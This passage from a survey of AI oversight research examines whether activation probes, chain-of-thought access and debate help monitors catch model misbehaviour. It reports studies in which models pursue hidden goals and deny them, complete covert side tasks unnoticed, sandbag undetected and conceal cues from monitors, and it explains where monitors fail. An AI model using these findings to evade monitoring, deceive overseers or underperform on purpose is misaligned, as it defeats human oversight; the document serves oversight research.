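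The near-tie could also have arisen because the monitors couldn't detect anything about the model's internal states. To rule this out, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. Trained monitors could identify whether the vector had been added or subtracted, even though the text contained no clue. The method can therefore pick up a signal that exists only inside the model, though it might still miss some natural signals, which may be much fainter than an inserted one.

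The researchers then separately analyzed the 13% to 17% or so of test cases whose label changed when they paraphrased the anecdote. In these cases, the target model's answer without the hint depended on the wording. Every predictor did worse on them, and the AUROC of the predictor based on answer probabilities was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Monitors trained on the original run had the highest average for all four models, often by a much larger margin than on the full set. The original states seem to help most when the content of the anecdote is a poor guide to what the model would have said.

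All of the controls process the text with the target model's own weights, so none of them is an ordinary text-only monitor. The target model chose its answers without random sampling, so anyone with its weights and the exact prompt could recompute its activations. They could also find the label by deleting the hint and running the model again. The experiment therefore measures how much easier the original activations make the prediction. A reader from another model family might do worse than any of the replays.

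### Turning activations into words

Some methods use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to translate a model's activations into words so that people can ask questions about them. This helps a monitor only if it conveys privileged information, meaning information about the target model that cannot be obtained from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these methods, LIT and Patchscopes, on models with 8 billion parameters. It used questions from earlier evaluations, such as what the currency is in a country that the text mentions.

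The baseline was a model given the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1, this baseline and LIT both averaged 64% correct, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, the baseline scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. The baseline scores were far below 100%, which left room for a gain, but the questions required only the text and general knowledge.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The ordinary model also averaged 64%, so a method that only recovered the text would match LIT's score.

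To create questions that did need privileged information, the researchers trained target models on biographies of invented people. LIT named the right country of origin 72% of the time when the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, and 3% of the time after the researchers shuffled the attributes. When both the names and the attributes were fantasy words, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers. In a reversed test, only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts. A faithful translation would have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question.

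The verbalizers were evidently answering from their own knowledge, much like the judges of the identical replies. The target model had stored the fantasy facts somewhere, but the verbalizers failed to extract them, so their score of zero on those facts is not evidence that internal states are useless for monitoring.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses claims that researchers can check by experiment. Each claim is that a particular edit to a prompt changes how often a model shows some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. According to Oldfield and colleagues, methods with access to activations predicted the outcomes no better than methods without it. The gap between the thresholds makes the labels reliable, but it excludes edits with effects between 15 and 50 points, whose outcomes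 may be the hardest to guess from the text.

### Predicting a model's mistakes from its own states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal states reveal if it will answer a question correctly. They trained some probes on the target model's states as it read the question and others, for comparison, on the states of different models reading the same question. They trained all the probes to predict whether the target model would be right, so the study is about errors, not misbehaviour.

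On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage over another model's. On TriviaQA, for example, using a model's own states instead of those of the best other model changed the AUROC by +0.018 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B and −0.010 for Qwen2.5-7B. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a difference existed but was hidden because the models often succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that Llama will succeed also predicts Gemma's success fairly well.

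The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On TriviaQA, the advantage of a model's own states became +0.034 for Gemma, +0.018 for Llama and +0.015 for Qwen, all statistically significant. On the mathematics set MATH, the differences for these models remained slightly negative, plausibly because any model can judge a problem's difficulty by reading it, whereas remembering a fact depends on the particular model.

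These figures are averages over the layers of the network, and they are small. Gemma's gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score, so the AUROC rose only from about 0.50 to 0.53. Using the best layer of each model raised Gemma's advantage to 0.081, but the AUROC was still below 0.6. The comparison also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Llama's states correctly indicate that Llama will be right, they will mislead about Gemma on questions where the two differ. The study is good evidence that models have some private information about their factual knowledge, but it probably overstates how much a monitor would gain from that information on ordinary cases.

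### Deception probes on familiar and new data

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for linear probes that detected deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reported scores of at least 0.998 at every model size it tested. A text reader could at best match scores this high. A probe could also achieve them by detecting some feature that happens to accompany deception in one dataset, rather than deception in general.

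Tests on new data suggest that probes often learn narrow features. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes on three datasets they had not been trained on. Their AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests and 0.606 on a sandbagging test. Probes trained on the new data, using the same compressed activations, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. The activations contained the information needed to do better, but the transferred probes had learned the wrong pattern.

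EleutherAI saw worse failures. For Qwen, one of the competition's baseline probes had an AUROC of 0.989 on Iris, higher than the baseline text judge's 0.964, but 0.480 on Notus. When the team ran five linear probes on a wider set of tests, each scored lies lower than honest replies on at least one dataset.

A high score doesn't prove that a probe uses privileged information either. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe detected false statements in transcripts of Google's Gemini with an AUROC of 0.979, without access to Gemini's activations. The researchers replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the probe read that model's activations. In this case, the activations were a way of reading the text with little compute.

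Better training can make probes much more robust. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on up to about 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, and performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at the largest size. Probe design also mattered. With Kimi K3 as the target model, a simple linear probe scored 0.89, while the two designs that combined many layers and text positions scored 0.98. Testing only the linear probe would have underestimated how much information Kimi K3's activations contain.

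### Cases that the text cannot settle

These results may mean that activations add little once a capable reader has the text. The best evidence for this comes from Notus and from the code-review task with Gemma-4-12B, where there was plenty of room for a gain but only a small one appeared. The results could also mean that most of these tests could not have shown what activations add, because a reader could work out or guess the labels from the text and its own knowledge. The verbalizer benchmarks have exactly this problem, and the larger differences on cases whose label changed under paraphrase also support this reading.

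The most informative tests use text that is a lie from one model and honest from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight target models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, and removed its reasoning from the transcript. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, which only one of them had. A text-only monitor without information about which model wrote a denial has no basis for judging whether it is true. The activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.995, with 94% recall at a 3% false positive rate.

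Across all eight models, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908 and its lowest was 0.63, so activations can add a great deal when the text is uninformative, but not reliably. A simpler method did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities of an admission and a denial. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking a censored model to classify its own response was also a strong baseline. A fair test of a probe therefore has to compare it with questioning the target model as well as with a strong reader of the transcript.

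A probe can also detect only what is active in the model at that moment. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. When the system prompt described a business customer, the probe caught the model's false denials almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. With a free user, the AUROC fell to 0.75 and recall was 2% at a 2% FPR. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free users, in which case its denial would not be represented internally as a lie.

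## Does the chain of thought help when actions already reveal the behaviour?

When an AI agent installs a program that nobody asked for, a monitor can flag the installation from the agent's actions alone. The measured benefit of giving the monitor the chain of thought therefore depends on both how much the reasoning reveals and how much the actions already reveal.

### METR's agents with a side task

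METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a prototype evaluation called SHUSHCAST in January 2026. The target model had only a main task in some runs, while in others it also had to complete a side task without alerting the monitor. The six main tasks ranged from looking up a vote count, which takes a person about two minutes, to a machine-learning exercise that takes hours. The nine side tasks included counting the fruits in a list, installing a software package with a known vulnerability and solving a difficult puzzle.

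The monitor read the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the target model was pursuing something other than its assigned task. For each pair of monitor and target model, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent runs.

When the monitors could not see GPT-5's reasoning, they caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task, compared with 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%.

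METR states in its summary that the gain for GPT-5 is over 50 percentage points, but the gain in the results is 28 points, a relative rise of about 54%. The summary is probably out of date. METR originally reported rates of 39% and 92%, then corrected them to 30% and 88%, and the gap was above 50 points both times. It corrected the rates again, to the present figures, in July 2026.

### Two explanations for Claude's small gain

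METR suggests two reasons why seeing the reasoning helped monitors less with Claude than with GPT-5. The monitors saw GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, and a summary may omit the revealing sentence. Alternatively, the monitors may have caught Claude so often from its actions alone that adding its reasoning could improve detection only slightly.

The second explanation depends on how much room the catch rate had to rise. If the highest attainable rate is 100%, Claude's reasoning closed 6 of the 28 remaining points, or 21%, while GPT-5's closed 28 of 48, or 58%. Compression near the top doesn't explain the difference either. In the equal-spread model, GPT-5's reasoning raised d′ by about 0.8, and the same increase would have taken the catch rate for Claude from 72% to about 92%. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over monitors of very different strength,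 but it suggests that the summaries are the likelier cause.

However, the highest attainable catch rate may be well below 100%. With reasoning visible, the two catch rates were almost the same, at 80% and 78%. The monitors included old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes overlook obvious misbehaviour, and some runs may be ambiguous whatever the monitor reads. If no reasoning text could have lifted the average much above 80%, there were only about 8 points to gain on Claude's runs, and the summaries gained most of them. METR's figures don't show how high the average could have gone, so they aren't enough to choose between the two explanations.

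One way to test the first explanation would be to summarise GPT-5's reasoning too. The same monitors would read the same GPT-5 runs three times, with no reasoning, with a summary and with the full reasoning. If the catch rate with a summary stayed near 80%, summarising would be an unlikely reason for Claude's small gain. If it fell towards 52%, summarising would be the leading explanation.

Testing the second explanation would require Claude runs with subtler side tasks, so that the monitors catch only about half of them from the actions alone. If the same kind of summary then raised the catch rate by 20 or 30 percentage points, the high catch rate in the original test had been hiding the gain.

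Both tests should use the same runs with and without reasoning, unlike METR's comparison. For technical reasons, METR could collect visible reasoning only on main tasks that were already public. The comparison also left out transcripts too long for a monitor to process, mostly ones with visible reasoning, and METR suspects that the shorter runs are easier to monitor. At OpenAI's request, only OpenAI models read the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning. Any of these differences could account for part of the 28 points, and METR warns that the results for GPT-5 and Claude are not directly comparable.

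The thresholds also add noise. With 120 innocent runs, the threshold for a 5% FPR depends on about six of them. When METR allowed for uncertainty in the threshold, the confidence intervals for some pairings of monitor and target model were around 50 points wide. Averaging over monitors reduces this noise, but a 6-point gain is still small by comparison.

### Obvious side tasks and nearly invisible ones

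METR's average also combines side tasks that leave very different amounts of evidence. The GPT-5 monitor caught nearly every successful run of the longer and clearer side tasks, such as the puzzle. The runs it missed were mostly ones where the target model could do most of the side task in its reasoning, so its actions contained only a short answer. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably catch these runs without seeing the reasoning.

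For a strong monitor, the chain of thought probably adds almost nothing on the first kind of task and a great deal on the second. With the same models, a test set of only long, clear side tasks could have shown no gain. METR plans to separate the two kinds in future work. One set of tasks would require the target model to change something in its environment, which a perfect monitor could always detect. The other would measure how much the target model can work out without any visible trace.

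The relative capability of the monitor and the target model also matters. METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. When monitors could not see the reasoning, the ratio of the target model's time horizon to the monitor's predicted how often the target model completed the side task unnoticed. Pairing a strong monitor with a much weaker target model therefore tends to leave little room for improvement. METR had less data on target models with visible reasoning, and the pattern for them was less clear.

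Part of this trend may have other causes. A weak target model that rarely completes the side task will also rarely complete it unnoticed, although METR also produced results for successful runs alone. The older models in the test also had no separate place to reason, so they reasoned in their output, where even monitors without "reasoning access" could read it.

### OpenAI's tests of why a model acted

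The chain of thought had a much clearer advantage in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. The research paper behind it, *Monitoring Monitorability*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. The action-only scores must have been well below the maximum to leave room for a gap that large.

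The design of the tests helps to explain why there was room. OpenAI divides them into three types:

- Intervention tests, such as those with added hints, ask whether the monitor can tell why the target model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solution paths, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the output has some measurable property, such as cheating on a coding task.

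In the first two types, the label depends on how the target model reached its answer, so an action-only monitor often has little evidence. The third type is the only one where a monitor can be expected to decide many cases from actions alone. METR's question, whether the target model had pursued another task, is closest to this third type. The two results are therefore compatible, and an average over OpenAI's suite is weak evidence of how much the chain of thought would help a monitor that only has to catch harmful actions.

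In OpenAI's evaluation suite, most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor overall, but chain-of-thought scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

OpenAI also gave the monitor more time to think when it was monitoring the model o4-mini. The extra thinking improved monitoring faster when the monitor could see the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers, so the gap between the two widened. A ceiling would have narrowed the gap. If the actions had contained enough evidence, the monitor would have found more of it by thinking longer and caught up. The widening gap suggests that the actions lacked the information, or at least that it was too hard to find even with extra thinking.

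In a more direct comparison of reasoning and answers, OpenAI asked a target model a follow-up question after it had responded, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Monitoring improved more when the monitor read the reasoning behind the new answer than when it read only the answer. Both conditions used the same question and target model, so the difference came from what the model wrote in its reasoning and left out of its answer. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

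### When the final answer gets shorter

The action-only score can also change while the chain of thought stays equally informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* gives a clear example. Its eight tasks add a cue to the target model's prompt, and the monitor must decide whether the model relied on the cue. In five tasks, the cue is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it is an extra condition the model should take into account, such as a user's preference or a piece of legal evidence.

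The study's score divides the share of successful answers that the monitor flags by the share that the cue can explain, with a cap at 100%. It doesn't count false alarms, so it is closer to recall than to balanced accuracy. For Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with its usual four passes through the layers, the scores were:

| Task | Action-only | Chain-of-thought-only | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgment (condition) | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
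| Knowledge (condition) | 80.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Preference (condition) | 83.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Health (answer) | 4.2% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Safety (answer) | 4.1% | 28.5% | 31.7% |
| Engineering (answer) | 14.3% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| Logic (answer) | 1.1% | 73.2% | 83.4% |
| Science (answer) | 5.0% | 66.2% | 64.8% |

One sentence in the paper describes the action-only monitor as also seeing the chain of thought. This must be a mistake, because the appendix analyses what the final answers alone reveal, and the action-only monitor scores far lower than monitors that see the reasoning.

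The chain of thought revealed the most on the three tasks with conditions, but on those tasks it also added the least to what the final answer already showed. When a model explains its choice of legal outcome, it usually mentions the decisive evidence, so the answer already shows that it used the cue. The solution to a logic puzzle, however, looks the same whether or not the model relied on the user's guess.

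When the smaller model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, stopped including explanations in its final answers, the action-only score fell. As the number of passes rose from four to six to eight, the score dropped from 93.5% to 69.1% to 31.8% on the legal task and from 46.2% to 17.0% to 2.6% on the preference task. An all-messages monitor scored 100% on both tasks throughout. The gain from the chain of thought therefore grew from 6.5 to 68.2 points on the legal task and from 53.9 to 97.4 points on the preference task, although the chain of thought was no more revealing than before.

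The researchers attribute this to shorter final answers. In one example from the preference task, the answer shrank from 156 tokens (words or parts of words) to 6, leaving only the letter of the chosen option, although the researchers had asked for a brief explanation in every answer. The reasoning still discussed the user's preference. However, they chose this example as an illustration, and answers did not shorten consistently across prompts. Extra passes also don't always lower the action-only score, since the larger model's score on the legal task did not fall.

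The gain from reading the chain of thought can rise even as the chain of thought becomes less revealing. When the researchers told Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to conceal the cue, its chain-of-thought-only score on the legal task fell from 99.8% to 92.8%, but its action-only score fell much further, from 95.6% to 49.6%. The advantage of an all-messages monitor over an action-only one therefore grew from 4 points to 48. This increase shows that the chain of thought became more useful to the monitor, but not that it became more open.

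Comparisons between target models have the same problem. Averaged over the eight tasks, adding the chain of thought to the final answer raised the score by 34 points for GPT-OSS-20B and by 13 for Gemma-4-E4B. Yet Gemma's chains of thought were slightly more revealing on their own, averaging 72.5% compared with 67.2%. Its final answers were also much more revealing, at 63.5% compared with 29.5%. The two models' averages may cover different questions, since the score counts only questions on which the cue helped the target model.

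Giving the monitor more text did not always help. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average score was 66.1% when the monitor read only the chain of thought and 56.4% when it also read the final answer. The answer may have distracted the monitor or made it more cautious about raising an alarm. The score does not count false alarms, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### System cards that separate the scopes

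In April 2026, Guan and colleagues promised that OpenAI would include monitoring results in its system cards, which report a model's capabilities and safety tests, for future frontier reasoning models. They also added such results to several existing cards. The figures they published with the announcement, for GPT-5.4 thinking, are all for the chain-of-thought-only scope. They can show whether the reasoning becomes less informative over time, but not how much information it adds beyond the actions.

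OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports recall for chain-of-thought-only, action-only and full-context monitors, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card at length. All three monitors also saw the inputs. The full-context monitor, which reads both reasoning and actions, is the type OpenAI uses to monitor Astra in practice.

OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* also reports that action-only monitoring worked better for Astra than before. Both changes would reduce the gain from showing a monitor the chain of thought as well as the actions. If a card reported only that gain, readers could not tell whether it shrank because the reasoning revealed less, which is worrying, or because the actions revealed more, which is welcome.

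The decline was also uneven. On some tests, monitoring remained almost perfect or closely matched the results for Sol. The commentator interprets a graph of the card's results as showing the largest declines on tests of destructive actions, on SHADE-Arena and on health questions, and argues that a model has the most reason to hide its reasoning in these cases. OpenAI attributes the overall decline to greater capability.

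OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring in adversarial tests that included tasks leaving very different evidence. In a sabotage test, the target model had to act in its environment, and monitors that read its actions remained hard to evade. In a sandbagging test, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection. A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model could have given the right one, and the chain of thought didn't supply the missing evidence. The chain of thought may add little in both tests, because the actions are enough to detect the sabotage and neither source is enough to detect the sandbagging.

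In a third test, Astra had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing another task. A full-context monitor instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics detected it every time. Most of the evidence was presumably in the reasoning, since solving a mathematics problem requires few actions. But the monitor knew what kind of side task to look for, and a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a test it could have passed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra, could not complete its own agent tests of monitoring, so there is no independent check on these findings yet.

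### Separating the two parts of the gain

Let R_A be the recall of a monitor that reads only actions and R_AC its recall at the same FPR when it also reads the chain of thought. The gain can be written as

R_AC − R_A = (1 − R_A) × c

Here c is the net share of the action-only monitor's misses that the chain of thought recovers. The first factor, 1 − R_A, depends on how obvious the actions were to the reader. The second factor, c, depends on the chain of thought and on the reader's ability to use it.

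METR's result for Claude and the smaller looped model's result on the legal task with four passes have almost the same gain, at 6 and 6.5 points, but the chain of thought supplied different shares of what was missing. It supplied about a fifth of what Claude's actions lacked (c = 21%) and everything that the looped model's final answers lacked (c = 100%, if we treat the study's capped score as recall).

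When R_A is close to zero, as on the looped models' logic task, the gain is a fair measure of how informative the chain of thought is. When R_A is close to its maximum, the gain mostly reflects how obvious the actions were. In between, as with GPT-5 in METR's test, it reflects both, so comparing the gains for two target models is informative only if their action-only scores are similar or the researchers also report c.

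The share of an action-only monitor's misses that the chain of thought recovers, c, is hardest to measure when there are few misses, which is also when it is most needed. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 misbehaving runs, c depends on the other five, and each run changes it by 20 percentage points. Those five may also be unusually difficult. Even if the chain of thought recovers only one of them, it could still reveal a great deal in the 95 runs where the monitor didn't need it, and it might become essential if a later target model did the same things less conspicuously.

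## Does debate help a judge who can already answer?

Debate is a proposed way for a person or a weak model to check a stronger model's work. Two copies of the stronger model argue for opposite answers, and the person or weak model acts as judge and picks an answer. The judge does the same job as the reader in a monitor, and tests of debate have the same problem with ceiling effects. If the judge would have picked the right answer without the debate, the debate can't improve that answer, and the result is little evidence of whether debate helps on harder questions.

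Experiments usually compare three procedures:

- In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, often over three rounds, and the judge then decides.
- In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In most studies, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.
- In the unaided baseline, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers.

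*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person's ordinary decision about whether to accept one model's answer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that this kind of help can work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without it.

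Consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, even on questions the judge could easily have answered alone. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin even when the judge needs no help. To find out whether debate is useful, researchers also have to compare it with the unaided judge.

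### Judges who could not read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made sure that the judge needed help by hiding the source text. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a tool marked the quotes that matched the text. The judges saw only the arguments and quotes. Their accuracies were:

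| Procedure | Language-model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The unaided language models evidently knew nothing useful about the stories, which left a lot of room for debate to help. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, scored 75.6% with debate and 92.5% when it could read the story itself. Khan and colleagues report how much of this gap a procedure closes:

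share recovered = (assisted score − unaided score) / (score with the text − unaided score)

Debate recovered about 60% of the gap to the score with the text. This measure is defined like c, the share of an action-only monitor's misses that the chain of thought recovers, except that c uses a perfect score as its upper limit.

Stronger judges recovered a larger share with debate than weaker ones did. A ceiling would have produced the opposite pattern, but even a strong judge can't work out the plot of an unfamiliar story by reasoning alone. Human judges also had room to improve on their 88% accuracy with debate. When the researchers pooled the answers of up to six people and gave confident answers more weight, accuracy rose to between 95% and 98%.

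### Judges with the same information as the debaters

Before hiding the text, Khan and colleagues had tried debate on ten ordinary benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. On nine of them, debate did worse than the best method that used a single model. GPT-4 already scored above 70% unaided on these benchmarks, so the researchers suspected the questions were too easy. They then tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. This left plenty of room for improvement, but in their informal tests the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue persuasively.

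Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two situations across nine tasks and four judges, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters. In three of the tasks, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better on these tasks with debate than when answering alone. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself.

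Five other text tasks, on subjects such as mathematics and logic, hid nothing from the judge. On these the advantage mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Debate compared with the unaided baseline |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

A ceiling could explain why a strong judge gains nothing, but not why it does worse. Debate can also talk a judge out of a correct answer, and a judge who usually starts with the correct answer has more to lose. Let q be the judge's unaided accuracy, b the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects and a the share of its right answers that debate spoils. Then

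change in accuracy = (1 − q) × b − q × a

Suppose that debate corrects 40% of a judge's wrong answers and makes 10% of the right ones wrong. With equally good debates, a judge who starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 percentage points, one who starts at 80% gains nothing, and one who starts at 85% loses 2.5 points.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the results were also poor because developers train models to answer questions directly, not to judge debates. They also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. On a logic task, 11 of the 12 errors were the judge's own mistakes in reasoning, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge therefore had room to improve on this task but often failed to use the help it was given. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, 6 of the 12 errors involved ambiguous questions that even a perfect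 judge could not reliably get right.

### Curves that are flat at both ends

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a simple model of how skill at a task depends on general capability. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent and give each player an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

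p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's rating in a particular game, E, depends on its general capability, g:

- E = E₁ when g is at or below g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is at or above g₂

Performance is flat below g₁, where the model is too weak to play, and above g₂, where it has nothing left to learn. Engels and colleagues demonstrated the upper flat part with a game in which two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once a model has found this strategy, greater intelligence doesn't improve its play.

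If we assume that good assistance works like extra capability, the model also implies that some judges are too capable to be used for comparing methods. Suppose a method raises a judge's effective capability by 100 points, α is 1 and g₂ is 1,300. A judge at 1,100 gains 100 rating points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 64%. A judge at 1,250 gains only 50 points, for a win rate of 57%. A judge at 1,300 or above gains nothing from this method or from one twice as good, so an experiment with that judge can't rank the two.

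On the Elo scale, going from 97% to 99% counts about as much as going from 50% to 75%, so the scale does not cause this flattening, unlike the compression of scores described earlier. A flat Elo curve means that the extra capability makes no difference to the task, which is closer to redundancy than to compression.

When the story is hidden, the unaided judge lacks facts rather than capability, so a more capable judge would still be close to guessing. Debate supplies some of the missing facts, which raises the level at which accuracy stops improving as judges become more capable.

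When Engels and colleagues applied their model to debate, the judges' ratings rose with general capability on three of four question sets. They stayed mostly flat on the fourth, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Kenton and colleagues point out that language models probably know much of this material. The judges may therefore have reached the upper flat part, but with only 20 questions per set it is hard to be sure.

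The rising curves don't show that debate helped either, because the ratings come only from games with debaters, and the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. Different rates of success by chance can also mislead at the lower end of the scale. A judge who guesses is right half the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the paper's other three games. This makes it hard to compare the paper's estimates of how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points more capable, which are 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for the other games.

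### Newer judges and harder tasks

Stronger judges can still gain when the task is hard enough and the help is good enough. The best evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a study that hid no information from the judge. The researchers found that most existing benchmarks were either too easy for recent models or unreliably labeled, so they chose competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult grid puzzles.

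In this version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The judge then labels the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic, so no model has to argue for an answer it believes is false. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one number for right solutions and another for wrong solutions, then averages the two.

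| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge solves alone | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 |

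The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, mainly because consultancy improved. In all three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A monitor that looks for wrong solutions would therefore have higher recall at roughly the same false positive rate.

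Among the programming judges, the strongest gained the most and the weakest gained nothing. Pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In those pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. A judge's headroom was therefore roughly the critic's score minus the judge's unaided score, however far both were from 100%. In the two unsuccessful pairings, this difference was close to zero.

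Those two judges also checked the solutions themselves less often. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Since both problems occurred together, and in only two of the five pairings, the experiment can't show which matters more. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals.

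In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what each judge thought before and after the debate. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the judges had access to the same information.

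| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

People started below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. They gained three times as many percentage points from debate as GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2 had far fewer errors to correct. Debate removed a larger share of GPT-5.2's errors (37%) than of people's (28%).

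Claude Sonnet 4 started from almost the same accuracy as GPT-5.2 but got worse with debate, so headroom can't explain the difference between them. At 85% accuracy, debate has to correct wrong answers at nearly six times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. Being slightly more easily swayed by persuasive arguments could therefore turn a judge's gain into a loss. Chance may also have played a part. If each model judged all 200 debates once, both changes amount to about a dozen answers, and these were two of more than 40 experiments with language models.

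Carro and colleagues found a similar danger when several copies of one model discussed a question. An outnumbered judge was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In panels of different models, the opposite was true.

These experiments test debate as an aid to a judge, but researchers also want to use it for training. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and others have since found that training with debate leads to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored) than standard training on AI feedback. Debate could therefore be useful in training even if it adds little to a strong judge's accuracy on a fixed set of questions.

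### Hidden facts or hard problems?

Kenton and colleagues object that hiding an article limits the judge artificially. Future AI systems will probably reason better and know more than people, not just have access to a document that people haven't read. An experiment with a hidden article might show only that debaters can pass on facts.

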